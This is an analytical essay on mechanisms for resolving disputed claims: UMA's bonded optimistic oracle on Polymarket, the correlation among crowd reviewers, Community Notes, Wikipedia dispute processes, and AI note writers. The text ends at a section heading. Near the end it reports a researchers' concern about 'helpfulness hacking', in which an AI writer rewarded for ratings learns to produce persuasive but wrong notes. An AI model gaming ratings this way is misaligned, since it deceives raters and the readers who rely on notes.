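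## Silence backed by a deposit: optimistic oracles

A Wikipedia reader who disproves a false sentence earns nothing, and whoever wrote it loses nothing. In an optimistic oracle, a proposer backs a claim with a bond. If someone challenges the claim successfully, the proposer loses the bond and the challenger collects part of it. Polymarket settles most kinds of contract through UMA's oracle, and researchers can use the public blockchain records to count the challenges and sometimes see which judges had bet on the cases they decided.

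### From proposal to vote

When a contract is ready to settle, a proposer picks an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750 under Polymarket's rules in late November 2026. A two-hour challenge window then opens. If nobody objects, the contract pays out and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward. Polymarket's *How Do Markets Resolve?* gives the reward as $5, while its *UMA Oracle* gives it as $2. Contracts on whether a price will rise or fall don't go through this process, because software settles them by comparing two readings from a price feed.

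A challenger posts a bond equal to the proposer's. The first challenge only sets the proposal aside so that someone can make a new one. The new proposal has its own challenge window and decides the contract if nobody challenges it. After a second challenge, the contract goes to UMA's token holders, who debate it on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 more hours. A disputed contract takes four to six days in all.

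Voters submit sealed, token-weighted votes and reveal them later, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their staked tokens to the winning side. UMA's *What is a Prediction Market Dispute?* (2024) explains the reasoning with the idea of a Schelling point, the answer that strangers converge on when each tries to match the others. If voters expect each other to vote for the truth, each can avoid a penalty by doing the same.

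The vote decides who gets the bonds as well. According to Polymarket, the winner recovers their own bond plus half of the loser's ($375). A challenger also wins if voters find that the proposal came too early or that the contract should pay out 50-50. UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* explains why the winner doesn't get the loser's whole bond. A dishonest proposer who saw an honest challenge coming could rush to challenge their own proposal from a second account. Paying the winner only half of the loser's bond makes this trick cost $375 instead of nothing.

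Since September 2025 Polymarket has been able to restrict proposals on a given contract to an approved list of addresses, so the statement in its rules that anyone may propose an outcome is no longer true of every contract. In November 2025 the list had 177 addresses, each with at least five proposals in the previous six months and an accuracy of at least 95%, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). Anyone may still challenge a proposed outcome.

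In July 2026 the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited new code that will link UMA's oracle to a second version of Polymarket. The code lets UMA's staff set the bond and the window for each contract. A proposal that survives its window takes effect only once an approved party settles it, and the code sets no deadline for doing so. The first challenge still opens a replacement round. Polymarket's November rules still gave $750 and two hours as the usual bond and window.

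### When a challenge pays

Consider a challenger who has not bet on the contract. They spend *c* on checking the proposal, post a bond *B*, and win *W* if the voters side with them, which happens with probability *p*. Their expected profit is *pW* − (1 − *p*)*B* − *c*, which is positive when

*p* > (*B* + *c*) / (*W* + *B*).

With a bond of $750, winnings of $375 and a checking cost of $5, the threshold is 755/1,125, or about 67%. *How Do Markets Resolve?* puts the winnings at $250, which would raise the threshold to 75.5%. Under UMA's formula for this version of the oracle, the winnings would be $250 if UMA first deducted a fixed fee of $250 from the loser's bond.

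The probability in this condition is the chance that the voters will agree with the challenger, which may differ from the chance that the proposal is false. A challenger who is certain that a proposal is wrong, but expects the voters to split evenly, is better off staying silent. A larger bond barely lowers the threshold, which never falls below two thirds, because the prize is always half the bond. A larger bond does make a false proposal more expensive, but UMA warns that a very high one may also keep out challengers who cannot afford to match it.

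Proposers need to be much more certain. Someone who earns $5 for a correct proposal and loses $750 for a wrong one should propose only if they are more than 99.3% sure (750/755), assuming somebody would catch the mistake. This caution may prevent more errors than the challenges do.

A challenger who has also bet on the outcome can profit with a much lower chance of success. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) reports that one trader stood to collect about $200,000 if the answer was "Yes" in a contract on whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by the end of May 2026. Including that sum, a challenge to a "No" pays if its chance of success is above 755/201,125, or 0.4%. Paying for a second challenge, to make sure of a vote, roughly doubles that threshold. A bond of $750 therefore deters frivolous challenges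 to small contracts but hardly any to large ones. In the terms used for Wikipedia, large bets raise both *d*, the rate at which people challenge false claims, and *a*, the rate at which they challenge true ones.

The same trader would gain from proposing a false "Yes" if it had more than about a 0.4% chance of being accepted. People who bet the other way protect a large contract, because they have just as much reason to watch it.

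### The verifier's dilemma

A checker has to pay *c* for every proposal they examine, including all the ones that turn out to be correct. If a share *q* of proposals is false, the average proposal brings in at most *qW*, so checking pays only if

*q* > *c* / *W*.

With *c* at $5 and *W* at $375, this break-even rate is 1.3%, or 2% with the smaller prize of $250. If false proposals are any rarer, nobody profits from looking for them. Checkers then drop out, and errors can become more common until checking pays again. This is known as the verifier's dilemma. As long as bonds are the only reward, some errors must remain, because checkers earn money only when they find a false proposal.

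The break-even rate is higher if voters make mistakes. A challenger who wins only 90% of justified challenges gains 0.9 × $375 − 0.1 × $750 = $262.50 on average, which raises the rate to 1.9%. Competition also raises it, since only the first challenger gets paid. The cost of checking matters most. If checking a claim takes $100 worth of an expert's time, more than a quarter of such claims would have to be false for checking them to be profitable.

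Polymarket's rate of false proposals appears to be well below the rate at which checking every proposal would break even. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructed the oracle's history from blockchain records. In November 2025, the newest version of the system handled 27,378 proposals and 64 challenges. Checking every proposal at $5 each would have cost about $137,000, and winning all 64 challenges would have earned $24,000. At that average reward per challenge, about 365 proposals would have had to be false for checking them all to break even.

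The people who did challenge must therefore have had some advantage over this imaginary checker. They may have used software to pick out suspicious proposals or had bets of their own. A trader who stands to gain $10,000 from overturning a false proposal breaks even when only one proposal in about 2,000 is false. The dilemma is worst for small contracts, where nobody has that much at stake.

### How often anyone objects

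Nechepurenko counted 1,604 challenges to 159,447 proposals up to the end of November 2025, a rate of 1.0%. Challenges were far more common once a contract was already in dispute, at about 17% of replacement rounds compared with 0.9% of original proposals.

Other counts use different denominators. UMA reported a dispute rate of 1.67% in 2024, over about 22,000 claims. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found that 558 of 140,582 contracts (0.4%) were disputed, though some contracts were still open and could have been disputed later. Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21% of its markets had led to a vote in the 12 months to May 2026. Even so, the number of disputes has grown with the site. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration in 2026 by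 mid-May, already more than in all of 2025.

As with proposed deletions on Wikipedia, the rate of objections is a poor guide to accuracy. A dispute rate of 1% could mean that 1% of proposals are false and somebody challenges them all, or that 5% are false and people catch only a fifth of them. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to check a random sample of unchallenged proposals. Many contracts depend on simple facts, such as who won a football match, so the true error rate is probably low.

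The share of first proposals that match the oracle's final outcome doesn't supply the missing evidence, because an unchallenged proposal automatically becomes that outcome. Nechepurenko found that 99.8% to 99.9% of first proposals on the newest version matched between September and November 2025, but nearly all of these were proposals compared with themselves, and Nechepurenko warns against reading the figures as a measure of accuracy.

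UMA reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month after it introduced the approved list. Experienced proposers may well make fewer mistakes. However, the count probably leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and the verifier's dilemma suggests that if errors became rarer, people would have less reason to check for them.

The number of people looking also matters. In November 2025 a single address made 45% of the proposals on the newest version, and five addresses made 71%. The 64 challenges came from 39 addresses. One person can control several addresses, so there may be even fewer proposers and challengers than these counts suggest.

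### Voters who have placed bets

UMA (2024) describes its voters as reasonable strangers with no direct stake in the outcome. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal compared voting records with betting records, and its findings contradict this description. According to Chepkova's summary, at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the result. In most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. *Strange Judges*, an essay on the same analysis, reports more than 300 disputes in which a voter had a stake.

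Barron's found a higher proportion. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, examined a random sample of 50 markets that a UMA vote had resolved over four months. In 36 of them (72%), people with live bets had voted, and all of those people voted the way they had bet. The figure may be higher than one in five because Devor sampled only markets that went to a vote, or because of different ways of matching wallets to accounts.

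Honest voters could also produce a perfect match between bets and votes, because someone who sincerely reads a contract as "Yes" will tend to bet "Yes" and then vote "Yes". A better test would be to look at people who bet before the disputed event, when they could not have known how the argument would go. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes were too small to change any outcome. That may be true of the sample, but it is less reassuring about the system as a whole, because ten wallets usually hold a majority.

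Polymarket responds that voters lose tokens for incorrect votes. More precisely, they lose tokens for voting with the minority, even when the majority is wrong. A contract on whether Donald Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026 shows how voters can follow one another despite sealed ballots, because they can announce their votes in a chat room. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Late in the month, a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced on Discord that they would vote "Yes", and the market's estimate of a "Yes" rose as high as 96.5% without any fresh news. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the contract settled as "No".

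The system is supposed to be safe because buying enough tokens to control a vote would cost more than a cheat could win. At the prices Devor gives, all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million. Half of them would cost at least $23 million, though an attacker would need fewer if many holders don't vote. A single market on peace with Iran reached $345 million (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Such totals usually count the same money each time it changes hands, so the possible profit is much smaller, and an obvious theft would probably destroy the value of the attacker's tokens. Even so, the margin of safety is not obviously large, and somebody who already holds many tokens would need to buy fewer.

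Some voters defend the conflict of interest. A prominent voter known as Scout, whom the voting group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, admitted to regularly voting on contracts they had bet on. Scout told the Journal that the only alternative to conflicted traders was "morons with no conflict of interest". The argument has some merit, because a trader with money on a contract has probably read its rules and followed the news. A disinterested token holder has little reason to do either just to avoid a small penalty.

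But the argument is about who should supply the evidence, and informed traders could do that on Discord without also having a vote, much as interested Wikipedia editors argue a case that an uninvolved closer decides. A ban on voting by traders would be hard to enforce, because anyone can open a second anonymous wallet. Polymarket's competitor Kalshi avoids the problem by deciding disputes itself, so its customers have to trust the company instead.

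### Disputes over facts and disputes over wording

The bond rewards people for finding out what happened, which is of little use when everyone already knows, as in the suit dispute. According to Wen and colleagues, some objected that the outfit lacked a matching set or a tie. A tailor could have determined whether the jacket and trousers were cut from the same cloth, but that would not have decided the contract, because the outcome depended on the contract's wording.

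The dispute over the Strategy contract was even more clearly about the rules. The company disclosed on June 1 that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31, and nobody disputed the sale. Traders who had bet on "Yes" argued that the contract was about when the sale took place, while Polymarket told voters that confirmation after the deadline "does not qualify". Contracts on the same question with later deadlines had already settled as "Yes" without a challenge. The Iran dispute was similarly about whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace. The Trump–Xi dispute involved both the facts and the rules. Few people knew whether the men had talked, and whether Trump's word was enough to establish it depended on the rules.

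In a dispute over facts, a challenger can improve their chance of winning by finding better evidence, and voters have a good reason to converge on the truth. More research adds little when the dispute is over wording, because *p* then depends mostly on which reading voters expect others to prefer. A vote announced by a large holder, or a clarification issued by a company, gives them an obvious answer to converge on. The accuracy of the result is also harder to judge, because if careful readers disagree about what a contract means, the vote partly decides the meaning, and an expert auditor might do no better.

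Polymarket's clarifications must not change the basic intent of a question, and most come early. Nechepurenko matched clarifications to rounds of the process and found that 83% came after the contract had opened a request for an outcome but before anyone had proposed one. The clarification in the suit dispute came after the second "Yes" proposal, a stage that accounted for only 3.5% of clarifications. By then Polymarket knew what Zelenskyy had worn and which side its wording would favour. It has also, in effect, overruled the voters. In one case Devor describes, it announced that UMA had got the answer wrong and then refunded traders.

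Clearer contracts would help, but it is hard to predict which words will cause trouble. The word "suit", for example, probably seemed clear until Zelenskyy arrived in The Hague. Wen and colleagues gave four AI models the rules of 1,098 contracts, half of which had ended in a dispute, and asked which ones had. The best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Newer models might do better, but the researchers think disputes usually arise from later events, such as conflicting reports, that can't be predicted from the rules alone.

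## Who reviews: self-selected crowds, panels, closers and experts

UMA lets whoever holds its tokens judge disputes. Other systems can pay strangers to judge assigned claims, wait for volunteers, appoint one person or hire professionals. Judges are more likely to be accurate as a group if they can tell true claims from false ones, make different mistakes from one another, and have a reason to look carefully. It is hard to get all three together. For example, people who care enough to volunteer may share the opinions that led them to do so.

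### Why 100 reviewers may count as nine

The mathematical case for large groups comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose reviewers vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. If *p* is above 0.5, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. When *p* is 0.6, the majority is right about 73% of the time in a group of nine and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. If *p* is below 0.5, a larger group makes the majority less likely to be right. When *p* is 0.4, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

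The theorem's weak point is its assumption that reviewers judge independently. If 100 people look up when the small-town bridge opened and all of them find the anniversary piece with the misprint, they will cast 100 votes for 1911 based on one newspaper article. Real reviewers are usually only partly independent, because they share some sources and prejudices.

Statisticians describe how far two reviewers' errors go together with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose *n* reviewers each give a numerical rating, their errors all have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error in their average rating then has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. For *m* fully independent reviewers it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

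*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For 100 reviewers with a correlation of 0.1, *m* is 100/10.9, or about nine. Adding 900 reviewers would raise it to just 9.9, because *m* cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 10. Halving the correlation to 0.05 would raise it to about 17 with the same 100 reviewers. The formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to majority votes. If it applied to majority votes, and 100 reviewers were each right 60% of the time, their majority would be right about 73% of the time, well short of the 98% for independent reviewers.

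It is hard to measure ρ for real reviewers. Two good reviewers will often agree because both are right, so frequent agreement doesn't show that they make the same mistakes. Researchers need to know the right answers to measure how much of the agreement is shared error.

The main kinds of reviewer start from quite different positions:

| Reviewers | Competence | What could make them err together | Reason to make an effort |
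|---|---|---|---|
| Paid panel of the public | Usually no special knowledge | The same headline or search results | A fee, often the same for careless work |
| Volunteer raters | Varies, but they can pick subjects they know | Political loyalties | Interest in the subject |
| Editors in a Wikipedia discussion | Often know the policies, sometimes the subject | Seeing one another's votes | Interest in the article |
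| A single closer | Knows the policies | One person decides, so no errors cancel | Standing among other editors |
| Professional fact-checkers | Trained in research | The same training and sources | Pay and reputation |

### Paid panels and professionals

Paying a panel lets the organiser control who judges and what they judge. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for money. Each person rated 20 news articles after reading only the headline and lead sentence. The articles were drawn at random from 207 that Facebook's software had picked out as worth checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

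The correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings averaged 0.62. When a politically balanced panel of eight laypeople could see who had published each article, its average rating had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. A panel of twelve that could not see the publisher's name reached 0.57. Neither figure was significantly below 0.62, so the researchers concluded that small panels can match professionals.

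This comparison makes the panels look somewhat better than they were. Their ratings are compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy and therefore easier to match than one person's ratings, while the figure of 0.62 compares individuals. If the three fact-checkers' ratings varied by similar amounts, a correlation of 0.58 with their average corresponds to about 0.50 with any one of them (0.58 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3)), and the 0.66 reached by a panel of 22 corresponds to about 0.57. On these figures the panels nearly matched a professional, which is still impressive for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article, at a cost of roughly $0.90 for ten ratings.

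In the same study, people who knew more about politics agreed with the fact-checkers more, as did Democrats and people who did well on a test of reflective thinking. Yet a panel of 26 drawn only from the better half on any of these measures did not significantly outperform an ordinary balanced panel, apparently because the weaker members' mistakes differed enough to cancel out. Choosing better raters did roughly halve the number needed to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement.

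Panels improved little beyond about 26 people. One reason may be that panel members shared errors, which recruiting more people doesn't remove. Another is that the fact-checkers' own ratings were noisy, so even a perfect panel would not have matched them exactly. Given one true and one untrue article, panels rated the true one higher at least 90% of the time when all three fact-checkers had agreed about the articles, compared with 74–78% when the fact-checkers had disagreed.

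In a harder test, described in *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) had about 90 ordinary Americans, along with professional fact-checkers, judge each of 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites within 72 hours of publication. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* (2021), an account by members of the team, reports that random and politically balanced panels matched the professionals' most common verdict less than 63% of the time. A single professional matched the others' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Panels of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the ratings reached 68%, on a set of articles where a single professional reached 69.4%.

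The team suggests several reasons why its results were worse than those of Allen and colleagues. Its articles all came from low-quality sites, and its unpublished research found that ordinary people judge such sites less well than mainstream ones. Its articles were also new, while many of those used by Allen and colleagues were months or years old and their accuracy was well established. Finally, its participants read whole articles, which may affect judgment differently from reading headlines.

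*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) used articles from both studies and varied how much work the raters did. One group opened each article and rated how misleading it was. A second group also searched for evidence and pasted a link to the best they found. A third reviewed links that liberals, moderates and conservatives in the second group had chosen. The researchers measured how well each panel's average rating predicted the ratings of a single journalist, and tested small panels of other journalists the same way.

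Panels of 16 or more people who had searched for evidence predicted the journalist's ratings better than panels of three other journalists did. Searching and reviewing links each reduced disagreement between liberals and conservatives. This is good evidence that effort matters, but only 28% of those assigned to search completed and passed the qualifying task, compared with 41% of those who only had to read, so the searchers may have been more conscientious to begin with. The articles were also at least three weeks old, and a search could turn up a fact-check that somebody else had published. The searchers might have done much worse with breaking news.

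Paid workers agreed little with one another even though they used a search engine to check statements by American and Australian politicians, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking. Their average could still be accurate if their errors cancelled out. But the thesis also found that workers' backgrounds affected how objectively they could judge, and errors from a shared background will cancel out only if the panel includes people from other backgrounds.

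Professional fact-checkers also disagree with one another. Allen and colleagues' three fact-checkers all agreed on an article's category only 49.3% of the time, and the correlation between their ratings fell from 0.69 on nonpolitical articles to 0.56 on political ones. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how the Washington Post and PolitiFact had judged statements by Donald Trump. The two agreed moderately about how deceptive a statement was and almost completely about the basic verdict. The agreement on verdicts is weaker evidence than it seems, because fact-checkers rate so few claims true that they would often agree by chance.

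These panel studies come closer to measuring truth than most research on crowds, but they treat professionals' verdicts as the correct answers. A panel is scored as wrong if it rejects a professional's mistake and as right if it repeats it. The studies can show that a crowd is a good substitute for a journalist, but not that it is better than one.

### Volunteers who choose their own cases

Paid panelists have to judge whatever they receive. Community Notes contributors can skip anything that looks like hard work, and in a large crowd they have little reason not to. Suppose a volunteer's vote matters only when the other votes are tied, and each of the other voters is right 60% of the time. The others tie about 23% of the time if there are eight of them, but only about 1% of the time if there are 100. Checking a claim takes as long in either case, so a member of the larger crowd has less than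 a twentieth of the incentive to do it. The jury theorem treats *p*, each voter's chance of being right, as fixed, but *p* may fall if people put in less work as the crowd grows.

Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, looked for signs of this in 2,250 posts about vaccines with at least one proposed note. They asked 382 people how believable the posts were and how difficult they would be to fact-check. Contributors had proposed roughly as many notes for the difficult posts as for the easy ones, but the best-supported note on one of the most difficult posts had about 25 fewer ratings than the best-supported note on one of the easiest.

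The missing ratings were mostly favourable. The number of unhelpful ratings did not change significantly, which suggests that raters abstained rather than rating the notes unhelpful. Because the bridging formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, abstaining can have much the same effect as rating a note unhelpful. X displayed a note on 10.5% of the posts that were easy to check, compared with 4.6% of the plausible posts that were hard to check.

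These figures measure coverage, not whether the displayed notes were correct. Raters don't seem to have ignored the difficult posts because more of them were true. When the researchers had an AI system fact-check every post, it was not significantly more likely to judge the difficult ones true. Weaker notes may explain part of the gap, since notes on difficult posts cited somewhat fewer sources. The difficulty scores were also rough, because only two people scored each post, they often disagreed, and they weren't necessarily Community Notes contributors. Random disagreement usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so the true effect of difficulty could be larger.

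A volunteer crowd can also rely on a small share of its members for most of its ratings. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters supplied about 80% of the program's 184 million ratings. The most active tenth were also the most one-sided in which party's posts they defended, and raters kept returning to posts by the same accounts. One person's prejudices can therefore affect thousands of notes, and the resulting errors don't cancel out as they would if each note had a new set of raters.

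To test the influence of the most active raters, the researchers re-ran X's published scoring code without the top ten, out of about 1.3 million. Of the 152,565 notes on display, 4,587, or 3%, lost their helpful status. Many notes pass only narrowly, so some would probably also drop out if the same number of ratings were removed at random. The researchers also let the code rescore old notes whose status X would have locked. The experiment measures how stable the decisions are, not whether the 4,587 notes were better or worse than the rest.

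Organised groups can also manipulate ratings, and Allen and colleagues think systems that let people choose what to rate may be more vulnerable to this.

The rule for combining votes may affect how people cast them. Twitter, as X was then called, replaced majority rule with bridging at the end of February 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it. They built a network of contributors, treating a tie between two people as friendly if one usually rated the other's notes helpful, and hostile if one usually rated them unhelpful. They then looked for the division into two camps that minimized the total number of friendly ties between camps and hostile ties within them.

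Under majority rule, the network had 74% fewer misplaced ties than if its friendly and hostile ties had been shuffled at random. Under bridging, it had 65% fewer, so the camps had become less distinct and hostility followed party lines less predictably. Hostile ties nevertheless rose from 32% to 39% of the total. The pattern was the same when the researchers limited the later period to people who had also taken part in the earlier one.

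If contributors' ratings depend less on their camp, their errors are probably less correlated, which would make the crowd effectively larger. A simpler explanation for the extra harshness may be that new contributors had to earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the eventual outcome, and the researchers point out that spotting one flaw takes less work than verifying a good note's sources. The program was also growing and changing in other ways, so the new rule may not have caused either trend.

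It is less clear whether the notes got better. Bertani and colleagues had ten outsiders judge the helpfulness of each of 160 notes. The average score rose from 15.5 before the change to 28.8 after it, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.155). The researchers drew the notes at random from each period, whether or not they had qualified for display, so the comparison is about what people wrote and can't show whether bridging picks better notes than majority rule.

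### Editors who can see one another's votes

Wikipedia editors usually read what others have written before they join a discussion. This lets them correct one another's mistakes, but it also makes it easy for them to copy one another.

Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, found evidence that political disagreement among editors can improve Wikipedia articles. They placed editors on a political scale from −1 to +1 according to how much text each had added to articles on American liberalism and American conservatism, and measured how mixed an article's editors were by the variance of their positions. More mixed teams tended to have better articles on politics and, to a lesser extent, on social issues and science. They also argued at greater length, cited Wikipedia's policies more often and had fewer angry flare-ups.

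On political articles, a one-unit increase in variance multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by 18.57. But one unit is the difference between a team whose members all hold the same position and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the statistical model used the same scale, an increase of 0.04 would multiply the odds by about 1.12 (18.57 to the power 0.04).

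The quality grades came from a program trained to recognise good Wikipedia articles from their content. They therefore don't measure truth or agreement, and a well-constructed hoax might score highly, just as human editors gave a quality award to an article on the invented "Bicholim conflict". The estimates of editors' politics were also rough, correlating at only 0.35 with the party loyalties that 28 editors reported in a survey. The researchers allowed for each article's length and number of edits and editors, but something else about an article could still have both attracted a mixed team and improved its quality. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) similarly describes political division among Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength.

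*WiDe-analysis* (2024) reports that Mayfield and Black found early votes in Wikipedia's deletion discussions to be strong predictors of the final outcome, which suggests that editors follow one another. Mayfield and Black used machine learning to forecast outcomes accurately in *Analyzing Wikipedia Deletion Debates with a Group Decision-Making Forecast Model* (2019), and assembled more than 400,000 group debates from Wikipedia for *Stance Classification, Outcome Prediction, and Impact Assessment* (2019).

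However, an early vote can predict the outcome without influencing it. If an article is plainly an advertisement, the first editor will vote to delete it and so will all the later ones. Researchers could test whether early votes influence later ones by hiding the early votes from some participants and checking whether they still vote the same way as the others.

If people copy each other, the effective number of reviewers falls quickly. Suppose there are ten editors, and each of the last nine has a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise judges independently. The first editor's errors then have a correlation of 0.5 with those of any later editor. The correlation between two later editors is 0.25, because both must have copied. The average correlation over all pairs, ρ, is 0.3, so the ten editors count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7, independent reviewers.

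Editors can also make the same mistakes without copying each other, because they arrive with the same habits. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) describes earlier work by Dario Taraborelli and Ciampaglia showing that people in deletion discussions tend to be either inclusionists, who usually vote to keep articles, or deletionists, who usually vote to remove them. Later research distinguished strong and weak members of each group and found that the mix of people present strongly predicts the result.

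An article's fate may therefore depend partly on who happens to turn up. If the two camps are equally large and seven editors arrive at random, one camp will outnumber the other by at least five to two in about 45% of discussions. Huq and Ciampaglia mention the article on the nuclear scientist Clarice Phelps, which editors deleted and later reinstated three times. New sources may have appeared between the decisions, but a change of participants could also produce such reversals without new evidence.

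Many of the people who propose deletions may make the same errors. Huq and Ciampaglia cite Tripodi's study of 22,174 biographies that editors proposed for deletion between 2017 and 2020. Editors were more likely to propose deleting women's biographies than men's, but also more likely to keep them after a discussion. The obvious interpretation is that the proposers underestimate women's importance and the wider group corrects part of the mistake, though the study only compares the two groups' decisions and has no independent measure of which women deserved an article. The research on herding and camps also predicts editors' decisions without testing whether they were right.

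### Closers, mediators and committees

A closer decides alone, with no other reviewers to offset mistakes, so the closer has to be more accurate than each editor in a group to match the group's majority vote. By the jury theorem, one closer who is right 73% of the time does as well as a majority of nine independent editors who are each right 60% of the time. Unlike a vote count, a closer who reads the arguments can also side with a minority that has better evidence. For example, if nine editors repeat a newspaper's mistake and a tenth has checked the town records, the closer can side with the tenth.

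It is hard to say how often closers do this, since Im and colleagues recorded only whether disputes ended. Mayfield and Black's accurate forecasts of deletion outcomes suggest that administrators usually follow the discussion, as they are supposed to. If so, their decisions also reflect any herding in it. Researchers could give the same finished discussion to several closers, each working alone, and see how often they agreed. If closers frequently disagreed, the outcome of a dispute would depend heavily on who volunteered to close it. Even perfect agreement would show only that closers are consistent. Testing whether they are right would require experts to settle the underlying question separately.

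On Wikipedia's dispute resolution noticeboard, volunteer mediators try to help editors reach an agreement when their own discussion has failed, but they don't decide the dispute. De Kock and Vlachos (2021), in *I Beg to Differ*, collected 2,520 archived cases. Volunteers had closed 2,134 of them without a verdict of success or failure, often because the editors had not discussed the matter enough beforehand. Of the other 386, mediation succeeded in 237 and failed in 149. The successes were 61% of the cases with a verdict, but only 9% of all cases.

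Success here means that the editors agreed. They could have agreed on the wrong date for the bridge, or one of them could have given up. Editors who persist with mediation are probably also more willing to compromise than those who don't, so the same volunteers might do worse with a random sample of disputes.

De Kock and Vlachos used these cases to build WikiDisputes, a collection of 7,425 talk-page disagreements, and trained models to predict which ones would go to mediation. The best model scored 0.29, where perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.10. Its score fell to 0.19 when it saw only the first half of a conversation. The balance between hedged and confident language was one of the useful clues. The researchers treated disputes that never reached mediation as more constructive, but acknowledged that some editors may not know about the noticeboard or may not want the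 extra work. When they read 35 of the conversations, their own judgment of whether the discussion was constructive matched that label in 25.

Since 2003, English Wikipedia has had an elected Arbitration Committee for the most difficult conflicts, and Spanish Wikipedia copied the idea. *Evaluating arbitration and conflict resolution mechanisms in the Spanish Wikipedia* (Sefidari and Ortega, 2014) examined all 89 cases that came before the Spanish committee in 2007 and 2008. Every committee member was an administrator, and an administrator was a party to 78% of the cases. The committee dismissed 62 of the 69 cases that ordinary editors brought but accepted 44% of those from administrators. Only a quarter of the accepted cases ended in the complainant's favour. The community suspended the committee for the first half of 2009 and voted that April to dissolve it.

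Sefidari and Ortega think the committee's narrow membership contributed to its downfall. The members were probably experienced and may have deliberated carefully in secret, but they were administrators, like most of the people they judged. Adding more administrators to the committee would not have cancelled out a shared prejudice in their favour. The figures don't prove such a prejudice, because ordinary editors may have brought more hopeless cases, perhaps because they misunderstood what the committee was for. To distinguish prejudice from weak cases, editors who weren't administrators would need to review the 62 dismissed cases without knowing who had brought them.

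## AI systems as writers and judges of disputed claims

Volunteers often skip difficult claims and experts take time, so platforms and researchers have begun giving some of the work to AI systems. On Community Notes, AI systems write notes and people decide which ones X displays. For prediction markets such as Polymarket, researchers have tested AI models as judges that settle contracts. Most studies of both roles have measured how well the AI system's output pleases human reviewers or matches their judgments, which is easier to measure than whether it is correct.

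### AI writers join Community Notes

In July 2025 X announced that developers could build AI systems to write notes. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* reported that these bots would have to earn the ability to write and people would rate their notes like any others. X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the system from inside X.

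X decides whether to admit a new AI writer based on 50 trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. A small model trained on past ratings must also predict that people would find enough of the notes helpful. None of these checks tests whether a note is true. Once admitted, a writer may submit more notes if raters like its work. X subtracts the number of its notes that raters rejected from the number that succeeded, then divides by the total. A result of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

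Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked at X, argued in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that human raters should still decide which notes are shown, even if AI systems help write them. In their view, trust in Community Notes depends on who evaluates the notes, not on who writes them. They thought AI systems could cover far more posts, but that human writers would still be better at breaking news and niche subjects. They also suggested that ratings could help train the AI writers. A program would predict how different kinds of rater would respond to a draft, estimate the note's score from those predictions, and reward the AI writer based on that score.

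They also listed four risks. An AI system rewarded for high ratings might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". Human writers might lose interest, notes might converge on one bland style, and there might be too many notes for the raters to handle. To help raters spot errors, they suggested that future research could have one AI system criticise a note while another defends it, as in AI debate. They didn't test this.

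### Two comparisons with opposite results

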